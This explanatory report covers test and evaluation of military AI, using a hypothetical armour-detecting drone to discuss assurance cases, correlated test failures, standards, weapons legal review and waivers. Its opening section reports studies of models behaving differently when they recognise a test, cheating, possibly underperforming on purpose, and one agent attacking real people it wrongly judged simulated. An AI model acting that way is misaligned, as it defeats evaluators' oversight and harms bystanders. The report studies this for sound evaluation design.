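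A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave differently. Anthropic's audit looked for internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice. According to cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the audit found strong signs in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

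Testers cannot reliably tell from a model's answers whether it has recognised an evaluation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified 80 per cent of evaluations but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

Three pieces of research suggest that awareness can push results either way.

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment where cheating was easy. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", it cheated in 7 per cent. The previous version barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and its author calls the findings tentative.
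- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse.
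- Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a security incident in which an agent under test tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. In reconstructions of the incident, the agent often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

The first two results conflict less than they seem to, because the line peralice added also hinted that the test measured behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen found that this kind of information is what changes results. A model may behave better than it would in service if it correctly infers the test's purpose, and worse if it gets the purpose wrong, so testers cannot apply a standard correction to the score.

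The possible error is large. Suppose an agent breaks its instructions in 7 per cent of tasks when it recognises a test and in 34 per cent otherwise, the rates in peralice's experiment. If it recognises 90 per cent of the test tasks, testers will measure

0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 34 = 9.7 per cent

If the system mistakes only 5 per cent of its tasks in service for tests, the real rate will be about 33 per cent. Even ten thousand extra test runs would not reveal the difference, because they would only measure the 9.7 per cent more precisely.

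Tests of ability are less affected than tests of conduct when a model suspects it is being tested. That suspicion does not enable a model to summarise 300 nights of reports correctly, so a high score is good evidence of ability if testers have ruled out cheating and leaked answers. A low score is weaker evidence of inability, since a model may deliberately underperform. Evidence that an agent stays within its permissions or refuses an unlawful order loses the most value, because the agent may behave differently when it is not being tested.

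Testers can reduce the problem by removing obvious clues and replaying real tasks from the unit's own records. They can also run each scenario with and without a statement of what it measures, and report both results. If the two differ widely, neither is a safe estimate of behaviour in service. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The best check is to compare test results with records of similar decisions in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do.

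Realistic tests also conflict with the limits on tools. An agent with real mail and accounts and a connection to other units has fewer clues that it is being tested, but it can do real damage if it misbehaves. If an agent can move supplies or assign weapons, testers may have to start in an artificial setting and widen its permissions step by step once it is in supervised use.

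## Combining the evidence: assurance cases and technical standards

After testing at all four layers, a programme has detection scores, flight records, crew trials and red-team reports, but a commander cannot decide from any one of them whether to use the drone. An assurance case uses them as evidence in a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use. When the argument concerns only safety, engineers call it a safety case. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), from the American standards body UL Standards & Engagement, defines a safety case as an argument that a product is safe "for a particular application" in a specified environment.

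### A case for the drone

The writers of a case start with a top claim about a particular use and divide it into sub-claims small enough to test. They attach evidence to each sub-claim and list the assumptions behind it. They also record doubts, known as defeaters, which *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) defines as anything that weakens or invalidates a claim. For the vehicle-detecting drone, the top claim could be:

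> In daylight over temperate farmland, at 100 to 250 metres and with at least 5 kilometres of visibility, the drone helps a trained crew find and report armoured vehicles in time, without unacceptable risk to civilians or friendly troops.

The table gives a short case with hypothetical results.

| Layer | Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The detector marks at least 90% of armoured vehicles and at most 2% of civilian ones | On unseen images, it marked 146 of 154 armoured vehicles and none of 150 civilian ones | The test vehicles resemble those in the field | Only 3 of the civilian vehicles were combine harvesters, which an earlier version mistook for armour (open) |
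| Systems integration | Reported positions are within 10 metres | All 60 live runs met the limit | Drones in service keep the same camera and processor | A hot processor delays results (closed) |
| Human-systems integration | Crews correct more mistakes than they add | 12 crews caught 60 of 120 planted errors | Crews in service have the same training | Trials lasted two hours, but watches last eight (closed) |
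| Operational | Units report vehicles in time to act | 18 of 20 missions succeeded in an early field exercise | The enemy uses decoys of known types | No harvesters were working nearby (open) |

The programme has resolved two of the doubts. Engineers repeated the runs with a heated processor, and commanders shortened watches to the two hours that the trials covered. The doubt about harvesters remains. A detector that mistook a third of all harvesters for armour would still have a 30 per cent chance of classifying three out of three correctly. Operational trials have to include flights at harvest time, with harvesters among the other civilian traffic. If the army needs the drone sooner, the programme can narrow the top claim to exclude the harvest season.

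The top claim holds only if all the sub-claims are true, so doubt about any of them reduces confidence in it. If evaluators are 95 per cent sure of each of the four, and their doubts are independent, they can be only 81 per cent sure of the top claim (0.95⁴). Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through a seven-part fragment of a case about whether an advanced AI model could help cyber attackers. To be 95 per cent confident in the fragment, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each part. They doubt that anyone could justify such high figures when the evidence includes judgements about the future, but they found that trying to estimate the figures improved the case.

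### The framework proposed for the Pentagon

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes using assurance cases across all the Pentagon's purchasing routes. Five of the seven authors worked at CDAO, which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

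Every system would have the same top claim, that it will achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope, without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. The work has three phases.

1. **Prepare.** The programme describes the mission, the system and its AI components. It then writes the sub-claims and decides what evidence it needs and who will review it.
2. **Establish.** Assessors test the system, developers fix what they find, and assessors check the fixes. This repeats until the reviewers accept the case for the top claim.
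3. **Maintain.** The programme monitors the system in service and reassesses it at intervals and after major changes.

The framework responds to the Pentagon's current practice of having separate offices review performance, safety, cybersecurity and ethics, each with its own criteria or checklist. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that passes two such reviews. A security team looks for familiar software weaknesses, and a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable, but neither considers that a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously. An official using a checklist would confirm that both reviews took place, whereas an assurance case would require evidence that the robot moves safely under attack, and the official would find none in either report. A shared case should also save time, because developers would not have to repeat tests or rewrite reports for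 each office.

The proposal leaves each programme to set the acceptable level of performance or risk, choose test methods and assign roles. Kapusta and colleagues call a system "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and accept the case for it. Two programmes could therefore follow every step and accept very different error rates, depending on who the stakeholders were and how much they wanted the system.

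### Whether the layers add up

Sub-claims all have to hold, whereas a fault has to get past every layer of testing to reach the field. Suppose each of the four layers misses 20 per cent of faults. If the misses are independent, the share that slips through all four is

0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 0.16 per cent

Now suppose that 5 per cent of faults are invisible to every layer, because all of them rely on the same data and simulator. At least 5 per cent then slip through. If each layer still misses 20 per cent overall, it misses 15.8 per cent of the visible faults, and the total is

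0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158⁴ = 5.06 per cent

Of 1,000 faults, about 51 reach the field instead of one or two. A fifth layer of the same kind would catch almost none of them. A cruder test that found only half of all faults, but used different data and no simulator, would catch about 25.

Layers can overlap without any fault being completely invisible. Say that half of all faults are easy and half are hard, and each layer misses 5 per cent of the easy ones and 35 per cent of the hard ones. The average is again 20 per cent, but 0.75 per cent of faults slip through all four layers, nearly five times as many as with independent misses. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general rule in an analysis of AI models that write software and AI models that check it. Adapted to two test layers, it is

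share missed by both = m₁ × m₂ + covariance

where m₁ and m₂ are the layers' miss rates, and the covariance is positive when the same faults are hard for both. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the two extremes for ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. They all fail together once in ten billion times if they are independent, and once in ten if their failures always coincide.

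Nobody has measured the overlap between the layers of a military test programme, but two experiments in 2026 measured it between pieces of software. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran detectors on scenes from a driving simulator. One detector got about 19 per cent of objects wrong, counting both misses and false detections. Five detectors of different designs all got about 4.4 per cent wrong together. If their errors had been independent and each had the first detector's error rate, that figure would have been 0.03 per cent. Similar designs shared more errors. The first detector and an older version of itself were both wrong on about 16 per cent of objects, compared with 8 per cent for the first detector and one of another type.

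*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. This time AI agents wrote the programs, and 48 versions passed an initial screening. In a million test cases, two or more versions failed on the same test case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification that all the agents had received. Letting three versions vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

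The layers of a test programme also share a specification. If the written requirement for the drone omits a type of vehicle, a detector that never finds that type can pass all four layers.

### Looking for shared blind spots

A programme can start by listing what its layers have in common. Ghanem's list for software covers training data, the models' ancestry, the supplier, the tools, the method of checking and the standard against which the checker compares results. Changing the supplier deals with only part of this, since two companies may train on the same public data. For the drone, a list might begin like this:

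| Shared dependency | Layers affected | Fault it could hide | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footage from one summer | Model, integration and crew tests | Vehicles missed on snow or stubble | New footage from another season and region |
| One simulator | Integration and crew tests | Reliance on sharp edges that only the simulator draws | Live runs of the same scenes |
| One labelling team | Model and crew tests | A vehicle type that the team labels wrongly | Other people relabel a sample |
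| One written requirement | All four | A vehicle type missing from the list | Review by users who did not write it |

Testers can then plant faults to measure the overlap. Ghanem divides a checker's miss rate on the builder's own faults by its miss rate on faults planted by someone else. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. Suppose a live trial reveals 40 faults in the drone, and simulation of the same version had missed 16 of them (40 per cent). Simulation also missed 10 of 50 faults planted by an outside team (20 per cent). The ratio of 2 suggests that the simulator and the drone share blind spots. The ratio would also rise if the planted faults were too easy to find, so the outside team should model them on faults found in other systems.

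Agreement between layers can be misleading. Suppose model testing finds 40 faults and simulation finds 30, with 24 found by both. The capture-recapture method, which biologists use to estimate animal populations, gives a total of 40 × 30 / 24 = 50 faults, of which testers have already found 46. But the method assumes that the two searches are independent. If both tend to miss the same faults, their findings overlap more, so the estimate is too low and the search looks more complete than it is.

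### Confirmation bias

The usual objection to assurance cases is that people who write them to get a system approved look for evidence that favours the system and stop when they have enough. This happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official Nimrod Review of 2009 found that the people responsible for the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for decades, and had missed serious dangers.

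One reply is to search for doubts as systematically as for support. The 2025 taxonomy of defeaters cites the view that such a search "may be an effective way to probe an assurance case". It also notes that the work is laborious and depends on analysts, who are themselves prone to confirmation bias. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend outside challengers whose explicit task is to find flaws in the argument. They would prioritise doubts by how likely each one is to be right, how much it would damage the case and how much work it would take to resolve.

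These replies are convincing if the challengers can run tests as well as read documents. A reader of the drone's case can see that three harvesters are too few, but only a test with more harvesters can show whether the detector mistakes them for armour. Doing without a written case wouldn't remove the bias. Officials would still have to weigh the same evidence, and outsiders would have less to challenge.

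### The available standards

Standards could spare each programme from inventing its own methods, but none covers a military AI system from its training data to its crew.

| Standard | Status in December 2026 | Main demands | Weapons | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E (system safety) | In force, last amended in September 2023 | Find hazards, remove or reduce them, and have the right official accept the remaining risk | Covered, including autonomous weapons | Detailed remedies for each level of risk |
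| UL 4600 (autonomous vehicles) | Third edition, March 2023 | A safety case for a vehicle that operates without human supervision | Not mentioned in its scope | Human supervisors; most details of security |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (machine learning in aviation) | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | Development and assurance steps for aircraft and ground equipment | Not mentioned in the committee's scope | Reinforcement learning, left to a later report |
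| ISO/IEC 25059 (AI quality) | Published in 2023 | A common set of quality characteristics | No special provisions | Required scores |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (AI management) | Published in 2023 | Policies, responsibilities and reviews across an organisation | No special provisions | The performance of any particular system |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Version 1.0, January 2023, under revision | Voluntary practices for managing risk | No special provisions | Acceptable levels of risk |

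The American military standard is the only one of the six written for weapons. The current version is the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on defence purchasing, lists AI and autonomous weapons among the hazards that programmes must assess. Analysts use methods such as the hazard analysis described earlier for the drone. For software, the software-testing company LDRA explains, they combine five categories of control with four of severity to determine the minimum amount of safety work.

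This scheme requires more safety work for software that acts by itself than for software that only informs an operator. This makes sense only if the operator is an effective check. If a crew catches far fewer errors than planners assumed, the system's rating will be too low.

The Pentagon has been considering changes to the standard since 2021. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps. The group could recommend revising the standard, as 882F, or replacing it with a civilian one. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) suggests using a car industry standard to fill one of the gaps, the lack of specific remedies for each level of risk.

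**UL 4600** is the standard closest to the assurance cases described above. Engineers still use it, and *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines it with a newer standard for automated cars. But UL 4600 assumes that nobody supervises the vehicle, so it would suit a drone that flies by itself better than a detector whose marks an operator checks. UL's published scope (2023) describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

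Aviation has a particular need for a new standard because its existing ones require engineers to trace each requirement to lines of code, and a trained model has no line of code for "recognise a tank". The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, has worked on the problem since 2019. In August 2025 the two bodies expected to publish the main document in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives the end of December as the target, with supporting material and a report on reinforcement learning to follow in June 2027. A military programme that starts now could use the draft as a guide, but it would be unwise to require compliance in a contract before the text is final.

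The ISO/IEC standards are more general. Testers could use the quality characteristics in 25059, such as robustness and transparency, to check that they have not missed a topic. A company can be certified under 42001 for managing its AI work well and still deliver a poor detector. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2026) released 24748-7 for defence programmes in February, but it covers systems engineering in general.

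*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from NIST, the US government's standards institute, is likewise meant for organisations of every kind. A notice on the framework says the White House ordered the removal of references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Removing them would make little difference to a test of the drone. A newer NIST draft is more useful to testers. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft's four-stage method for organisations designing their own evaluations, including those of language models and agents. The comment period ended on 6 October.

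### The 22 model practices

Experts from the United States, China, India and Europe have agreed on a list of test and evaluation practices written specifically for military AI. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises the white paper they completed after nearly two years of unofficial talks among academics and former officials. Fifteen of the practices concern test programmes and seven concern governments.

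| Subject | Practices |
|---|---|
| Realism | Use data from conditions close to deployment; test edge cases and fail-safe modes in harsh conditions; state when simulation will replace live tests and how testers will validate it |
| Scope | Test components and the whole system; include the users; match methods to how well people can interpret the model; give language models special attention |
| Timing | Include test requirements from the start of design; keep testing throughout the system's life; manage data throughout; analyse hazards again before use in a new setting; check that deployed systems still meet their goals |
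| Consequences | Identify possible catastrophic errors, especially in strategic command systems; make it possible to check legal compliance; plan how to communicate results |
| Governments | Draw on civilian standards; consider a role for the United Nations; share lessons; consider standards for investigating serious incidents; publish parts of their test processes; consider which practices could become binding; follow the precautionary principle until they have more experience |

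The list is not binding and contains no numbers. Its main value is that Chinese and American experts accepted the same description of sound testing, which their governments could use as a starting point for talks. The last practice is far more cautious than the Pentagon's current strategy, which treats delay as the greater risk.

### Readiness gates and missing pass marks

Managers also need a summary of progress. To make up for the weakness of technology readiness levels on AI, Browne and Bailey propose adding five gates, each with its own minimum:

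- **Alignment:** the system keeps to its commanders' goals and limits. A munition that circles while searching for targets, for example, must respect no-strike zones.
- **Justified confidence:** test results across varied conditions, including trials with users, support its use.
- **Governance:** the programme controls versions, can shut the system down and has the contractual right to inspect the model.
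- **Data readiness:** the training and test data are adequate for the mission.
- **Human readiness:** users have the training and procedures they need.

Separate gates prevent a strong result in one area from hiding a weak one in another. On a ten-point scale, a system that scores 9 in four areas and 2 in human readiness averages 7.6 but would fail the fifth gate. Browne and Bailey acknowledge that deciding what counts as "aligned enough" is partly a value judgement.

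None of the documents above gives the share of armoured vehicles that a detector must find, the share of errors that its crew must catch, or a rule for combining evidence from layers that share data. MIL-STD-882E comes closest, because it ranks risks and because Pentagon rules specify who may accept them.

A standard could set minimum rules for each level of severity, such as the statistical confidence required, the number of independent encounters in each kind of terrain, and the share of evidence that must come from data no other layer has used. A single pass mark for all military AI would make little sense, since a forecast of gearbox failures can tolerate errors that a targeting system cannot. Programmes would therefore choose their own detection rates, but would have to record them in the assurance case before the tests began.

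## Operational trials, legal review and approval to field

The test vehicles included only three combine harvesters, so the drone's assurance case still does not establish how often the detector mistakes harvesters for armour. An operational trial can examine this with ordinary soldiers, real farm traffic and an opponent who fights back. Lawyers and senior officials then use the results to decide whether and where the army may use the drone.

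### From readiness review to report

The trial starts with a test readiness review. Testers confirm that the software version is frozen, the crews have had their normal training and no more, the recording equipment works and the range is safe. Under the Department of Defense manual on AI, they schedule and repeat this review according to the mission-based risk assessment and any major disruption to the programme. A new model that arrives a week before the first flight would be a good reason to repeat it. The test plan must also specify whether anyone will train a model during the trial, and which data are real and which are synthetic.

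Suppose 12 crews fly 48 missions over three weeks at harvest time. They use the detector on half of the missions and search the video themselves on the other half. An opposing unit hides its vehicles, sets out decoys and jams the radio link whenever it likes. All artillery fire is simulated. Meanwhile, testers run the same frozen model on the independent dataset, which covers more kinds of terrain than three weeks of flying can.

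| Subject | Hypothetical result | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Crews found the enemy column in time on 20 of 24 missions with the detector and 14 of 24 without it | Probably useful, though a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in nine |
| Suitability | Drones were ready for 44 of 48 missions, but crews needed the contractor's engineer five times to restart the detector | Not yet suitable, because a unit in the field would have no such engineer |
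| Survivability | Jamming cut the link on six flights; five drones flew home and one crashed | Acceptable if units carry spares |
| Lethality | Of 40 simulated artillery attacks, 31 were on armoured vehicles, 8 on decoys and 1 on a harvester | Decoys drew a fifth of the fire |

The drone carries no weapon, so lethality here means what the guns hit with its help. The detector misidentified 6 of the 60 harvesters in the trial as armour, and the crews rejected five of these detections but attacked the sixth. This confirms the suspected fault with harvesters, but its size is uncertain because one attack in 60 encounters is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true attack rate of up to about 8 per cent.

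A report like this is useful because it gives the number of attempts, which is missing from public accounts of the X-62A's 27 successful intercepts in April 2026. Succeeding in all of 27 independent attempts would demonstrate a success rate of at least about 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but if there were 40 attempts, the aircraft succeeded only about two times in three.

### Was the trial adequate?

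The manual tells testers to define criteria for an adequate trial and suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how well the test data match the operating environment.

Testers can calculate simple versions of both measures from the pairs of conditions they counted when checking the developer's data. If five of the 50 pairs in the trial data never occur in the training data, the difference from training is 5 / 50, or 10 per cent. If the trial included 48 of the 60 pairs that the army expects to meet in the theatre of operations, the match with the environment is 48 / 60, or 80 per cent.

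Counting pairs shows what is missing, but a trial can include every condition and still have them in the wrong proportions.

| Weather | Share of trial encounters | Expected share in the theatre | Recall in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 60% | 95% |
| Haze | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Rain | 0% | 10% | Not measured |

The detector's average recall in the trial is 92.5 per cent, which meets a requirement of 90 per cent. When recall is weighted by the theatre's weather, clear weather and haze contribute 78 percentage points, and rain adds between 0 and 10. Recall in service would therefore be between 78 and 88 per cent, below the requirement even if the detector never failed in rain.

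To interpret a score, testers need to know how closely the test data resemble both the training set and the theatre. Good results are least reassuring when the data resemble the training set but not the theatre. Failures on data that resemble neither may have little bearing on the mission. The most informative data match the theatre and are new to the model.

The manual sets no minimum for either measure. A universal minimum would be easy to meet without representative testing, because the result depends on which conditions the testers list. If nobody lists dust, a trial without dust scores no lower. The users and intelligence staff who know the theatre should agree on the list and the expected proportions before the trial.

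### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies to any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article prescribes no procedure or standard of evidence and does not require states to publish their conclusions. The treaty binds more than 170 states, including Britain, China, Russia and nearly all NATO members. The United States, India, Israel, Iran, Pakistan and Türkiye are not parties.

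The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (DoD Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires a legal review before the military buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The review must cover domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. Weapons that need senior approval get a preliminary legal review before formal development and a complete one before fielding.

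A lawyer cannot complete the legal review of a trained model by reading its specification. *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) proposes asking whether testers can prove that a specific system performs its task lawfully in a specific context. Callahan works for Scale AI, which sells AI testing, so has a commercial interest in the answer. But the question is the right one, because the same model can be lawful to use in one place and not in another.

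**Distinction** is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. The evidence has to include the mix of traffic and the errors that remain after the crew has checked the detector's marks. Suppose the detector marks 90 per cent of armoured vehicles and 2 per cent of civilian ones, and the crew approves 98 per cent of the correct marks and 25 per cent of the false ones. On a road with 10 armoured and 200 civilian vehicles, the crew would approve about nine attacks on armoured vehicles and one on a civilian vehicle. With only one armoured vehicle and the same civilian traffic, more than half of the approved attacks would be on civilian vehicles.

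The law of war sets no permitted error rate, so the lawyer has to judge whether and where commanders can use the system with adequate precautions. To do that, the lawyer needs results for each type of civilian vehicle, with ambulances and buses listed separately, and for deliberately ambiguous cases. Callahan gives the example of a convoy of identical pickup trucks, a model that both civilians and irregular fighters drive. If nobody can tell from the air which group is driving, more test images will not help, and the system should refer the case to someone with other information.

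**Proportionality** forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. No test can measure that balance, since the advantage depends on the commander's plan. Tests can supply the facts that go into the estimate of harm:

- How far from the aim point do munitions land, and how large an area do they affect?
- How many of the civilians near a target does the system fail to count? If it misses 40 per cent and reports six people, the best estimate is ten.
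- How long does an attack take, and until when can the crew stop it? A bus travelling at 10 metres per second covers 400 metres in 40 seconds.

Language models that recommend strikes need different evidence. Callahan suggests giving them simulated problems and checking whether they offer less harmful options, such as a smaller munition, and whether they advise against a strike when the harm would be excessive. One reason to test this is that, in a benchmark by Scale AI and a Washington think tank, language models were more likely to recommend escalation by the United States or Britain than by China, Russia or India. However, the answer key for a proportionality benchmark would contain the opinions of the lawyers who wrote it, and experienced lawyers can disagree about what is excessive. Testers would do better to have several lawyers answer each problem independently and to report how often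 the model's answers fall outside the range of theirs.

The legal conclusion depends on these results, so it may lapse when the software changes. Suppose an update cuts the share of civilian vehicles that the detector marks from 2 per cent to 1.5, but raises the share of ambulances from 1 per cent to 6. The new version is better on average, and the lawyer's finding about ambulances no longer has any evidence behind it. A review should therefore name the exact version, the places and targets it covers, and the test results it relies on, so that engineers can tell which changes reopen it. (Which updates are large enough to require new tests is a question for monitoring in service.)

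### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires testing for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and adds a senior review for some of them. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive does not ban any type of weapon, although Lawfare notes that many people inside and outside the Pentagon believe it does.

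Weapons of both kinds must go through realistic developmental and operational testing, whatever purchasing route the programme uses. The tests must show that a weapon works as expected against an adaptive enemy and stays within the time and area its commander intended, or stops and requests instructions if it cannot. Testers must also analyse unplanned behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI. Changes made after the initial operational test need further testing to check that they have not weakened critical safety features.

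Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They review the design and the test plans. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering, and the three look for demonstrated results, including evidence that operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", completed tests in realistic conditions, and a working monitoring system. Basumallik and colleagues, citing a congressional analyst, explain that a person can exercise such judgement without manual control, by assessing the area and launching a weapon that then operates by itself.

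Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, even if the programme calls it a prototype. A munition labelled experimental therefore still needs legal review if a unit is to take it to war.

| Hypothetical system | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle-detecting drone | Unarmed platform, outside the directive | No |
| An armed drone that fires only at a tank its operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
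| A gun that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base while an operator supervises | Local defence against objects, not people | No |
| A similar supervised gun that protects uncrewed vehicles on deployment | Defence of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles | No |
| A jammer that chooses which enemy radios to disrupt | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | No |
| A munition that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

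The exemption from senior review for supervised local defence covers urgent and mass attacks, when people may be too slow to approve each shot. Patriot's automatic mode is close to what the exemption describes, and Patriot's errors killed three aircrew in 2003. The exemption requires that the targets be objects, but a system that mistakes an aircraft for a missile will still kill the people in it. Exempt weapons therefore need operational tests with friendly aircraft as much as weapons that go through the review.

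The first row is also open to challenge. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system, even if the missile is on another vehicle. The vehicle-detecting drone leaves those decisions to a crew. If an update let it send coordinates straight to the guns, the result would in effect be an autonomous weapon, and a review of the unarmed aircraft alone would miss this.

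A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive does not define "substantially" or give a figure for the "sufficient confidence" that testing must provide.

### The revision due in 2026

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 told the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year after that. There was no public sign of a new version by early December. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the Secretary how the department would protect American and allied troops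 if the revision compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act would put the review process into law, set test criteria and create a database of failures and near misses. It would also give a central role to DOT&E, whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds. The House draft described earlier would also require procedures that identify which commander is responsible for each use of force. The negotiated text of the act, which the Senate Armed Services Committee released on 8 December, could differ from either draft.

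### Waivers and the Barrier Removal Board

In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the officials who conduct it. The waiver clause covers only the approvals and their criteria. The directive requires testing and a legal review in other sections, so by its wording a waiver leaves those requirements in force. In practice, however, a waiver removes the meeting at which someone would ask to see the test results.

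The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced by AGORA, requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver under the directive or its successor. The notice must describe the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The section also adds legal reviews to the yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon must send Congress until the end of 2029.

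This gives Congress information but no veto, and the information may come late. Notice of a waiver issued on the first day of the 38-day campaign against Iran could lawfully have arrived after most of the campaign was over. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon also does not have to tell the committees promptly if a waiver lasts longer than it first predicted.

The Barrier Removal Board offers a much broader way to avoid test requirements. The Pentagon's AI strategy created the board in January 2026 with power to waive requirements that are not in statute. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, quotes the Secretary as saying the board will target "anything that slows down the acceleration of AI capabilities".

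The board cannot waive test duties set by statute. Title 10 of the US Code establishes DOT&E, bars major weapon programmes from going beyond low-rate production before an initial operational test, and requires survivability and lethality testing of covered systems. These laws apply mainly to large programmes, so a cheap drone or a targeting tool may fall outside them. The law of war also binds the United States whatever the board decides.

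The more detailed requirements for AI, including the independent test dataset, the adequacy criteria, and the rules in Directive 3000.09, are department policy. Even the American duty to conduct a legal review comes from directives, whereas a party to Additional Protocol I has a treaty obligation. As the strategy is worded, the board could waive any of these requirements. It is unclear whether Section 1061 would apply to such a waiver, because the section refers to waivers "under" the directive and the board's power comes from elsewhere. Congress could close this gap by requiring notice of any decision that sets aside the directive's requirements, whoever makes it.

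Congress has made some testing faster. Kraus notes that Section 218 of the same act creates an alternative test pathway for new software programmes.

### Four possible decisions

Officials do not have to choose between approving a system and rejecting it.

| Decision | Evidence it needs | What it could mean for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Reject, or return to the developer | A serious fault that no practical limit can contain, or too little evidence to tell | Crews attack civilian vehicles in every kind of terrain |
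| Limit to some conditions | Good results inside a boundary that users can recognise, and a way to enforce it | No use over farmland during the harvest |
| Field with monitoring | Requirements met; remaining faults rare, quick to notice and possible to correct | Use during the harvest, with a second observer and a daily check of recorded attacks |
| Approve fully | Requirements met across the whole operating envelope, with typical crews and under attack; serious doubts closed | Use in all the conditions named in the requirement |

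The trial above supports the second decision, once engineers have fixed the restarts. It doesn't support the third, because crews attacked a harvester in one of 60 encounters, which is too small a sample to show that such attacks are rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that crews attack fewer than 1 per cent of the harvesters they meet, testers would need 299 encounters without an attack.

A limit works only if soldiers can apply it. "No use during the harvest" is clear, whereas "no use when the model is uncertain" requires a judgement the crew may be unable to make. Limits also tend to weaken once a unit depends on a system. A staged approval can guard against this by expiring on a fixed date unless testers have delivered the missing evidence, and by stating in advance which results would lead to it being widened or withdrawn.

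### The cost of waiting

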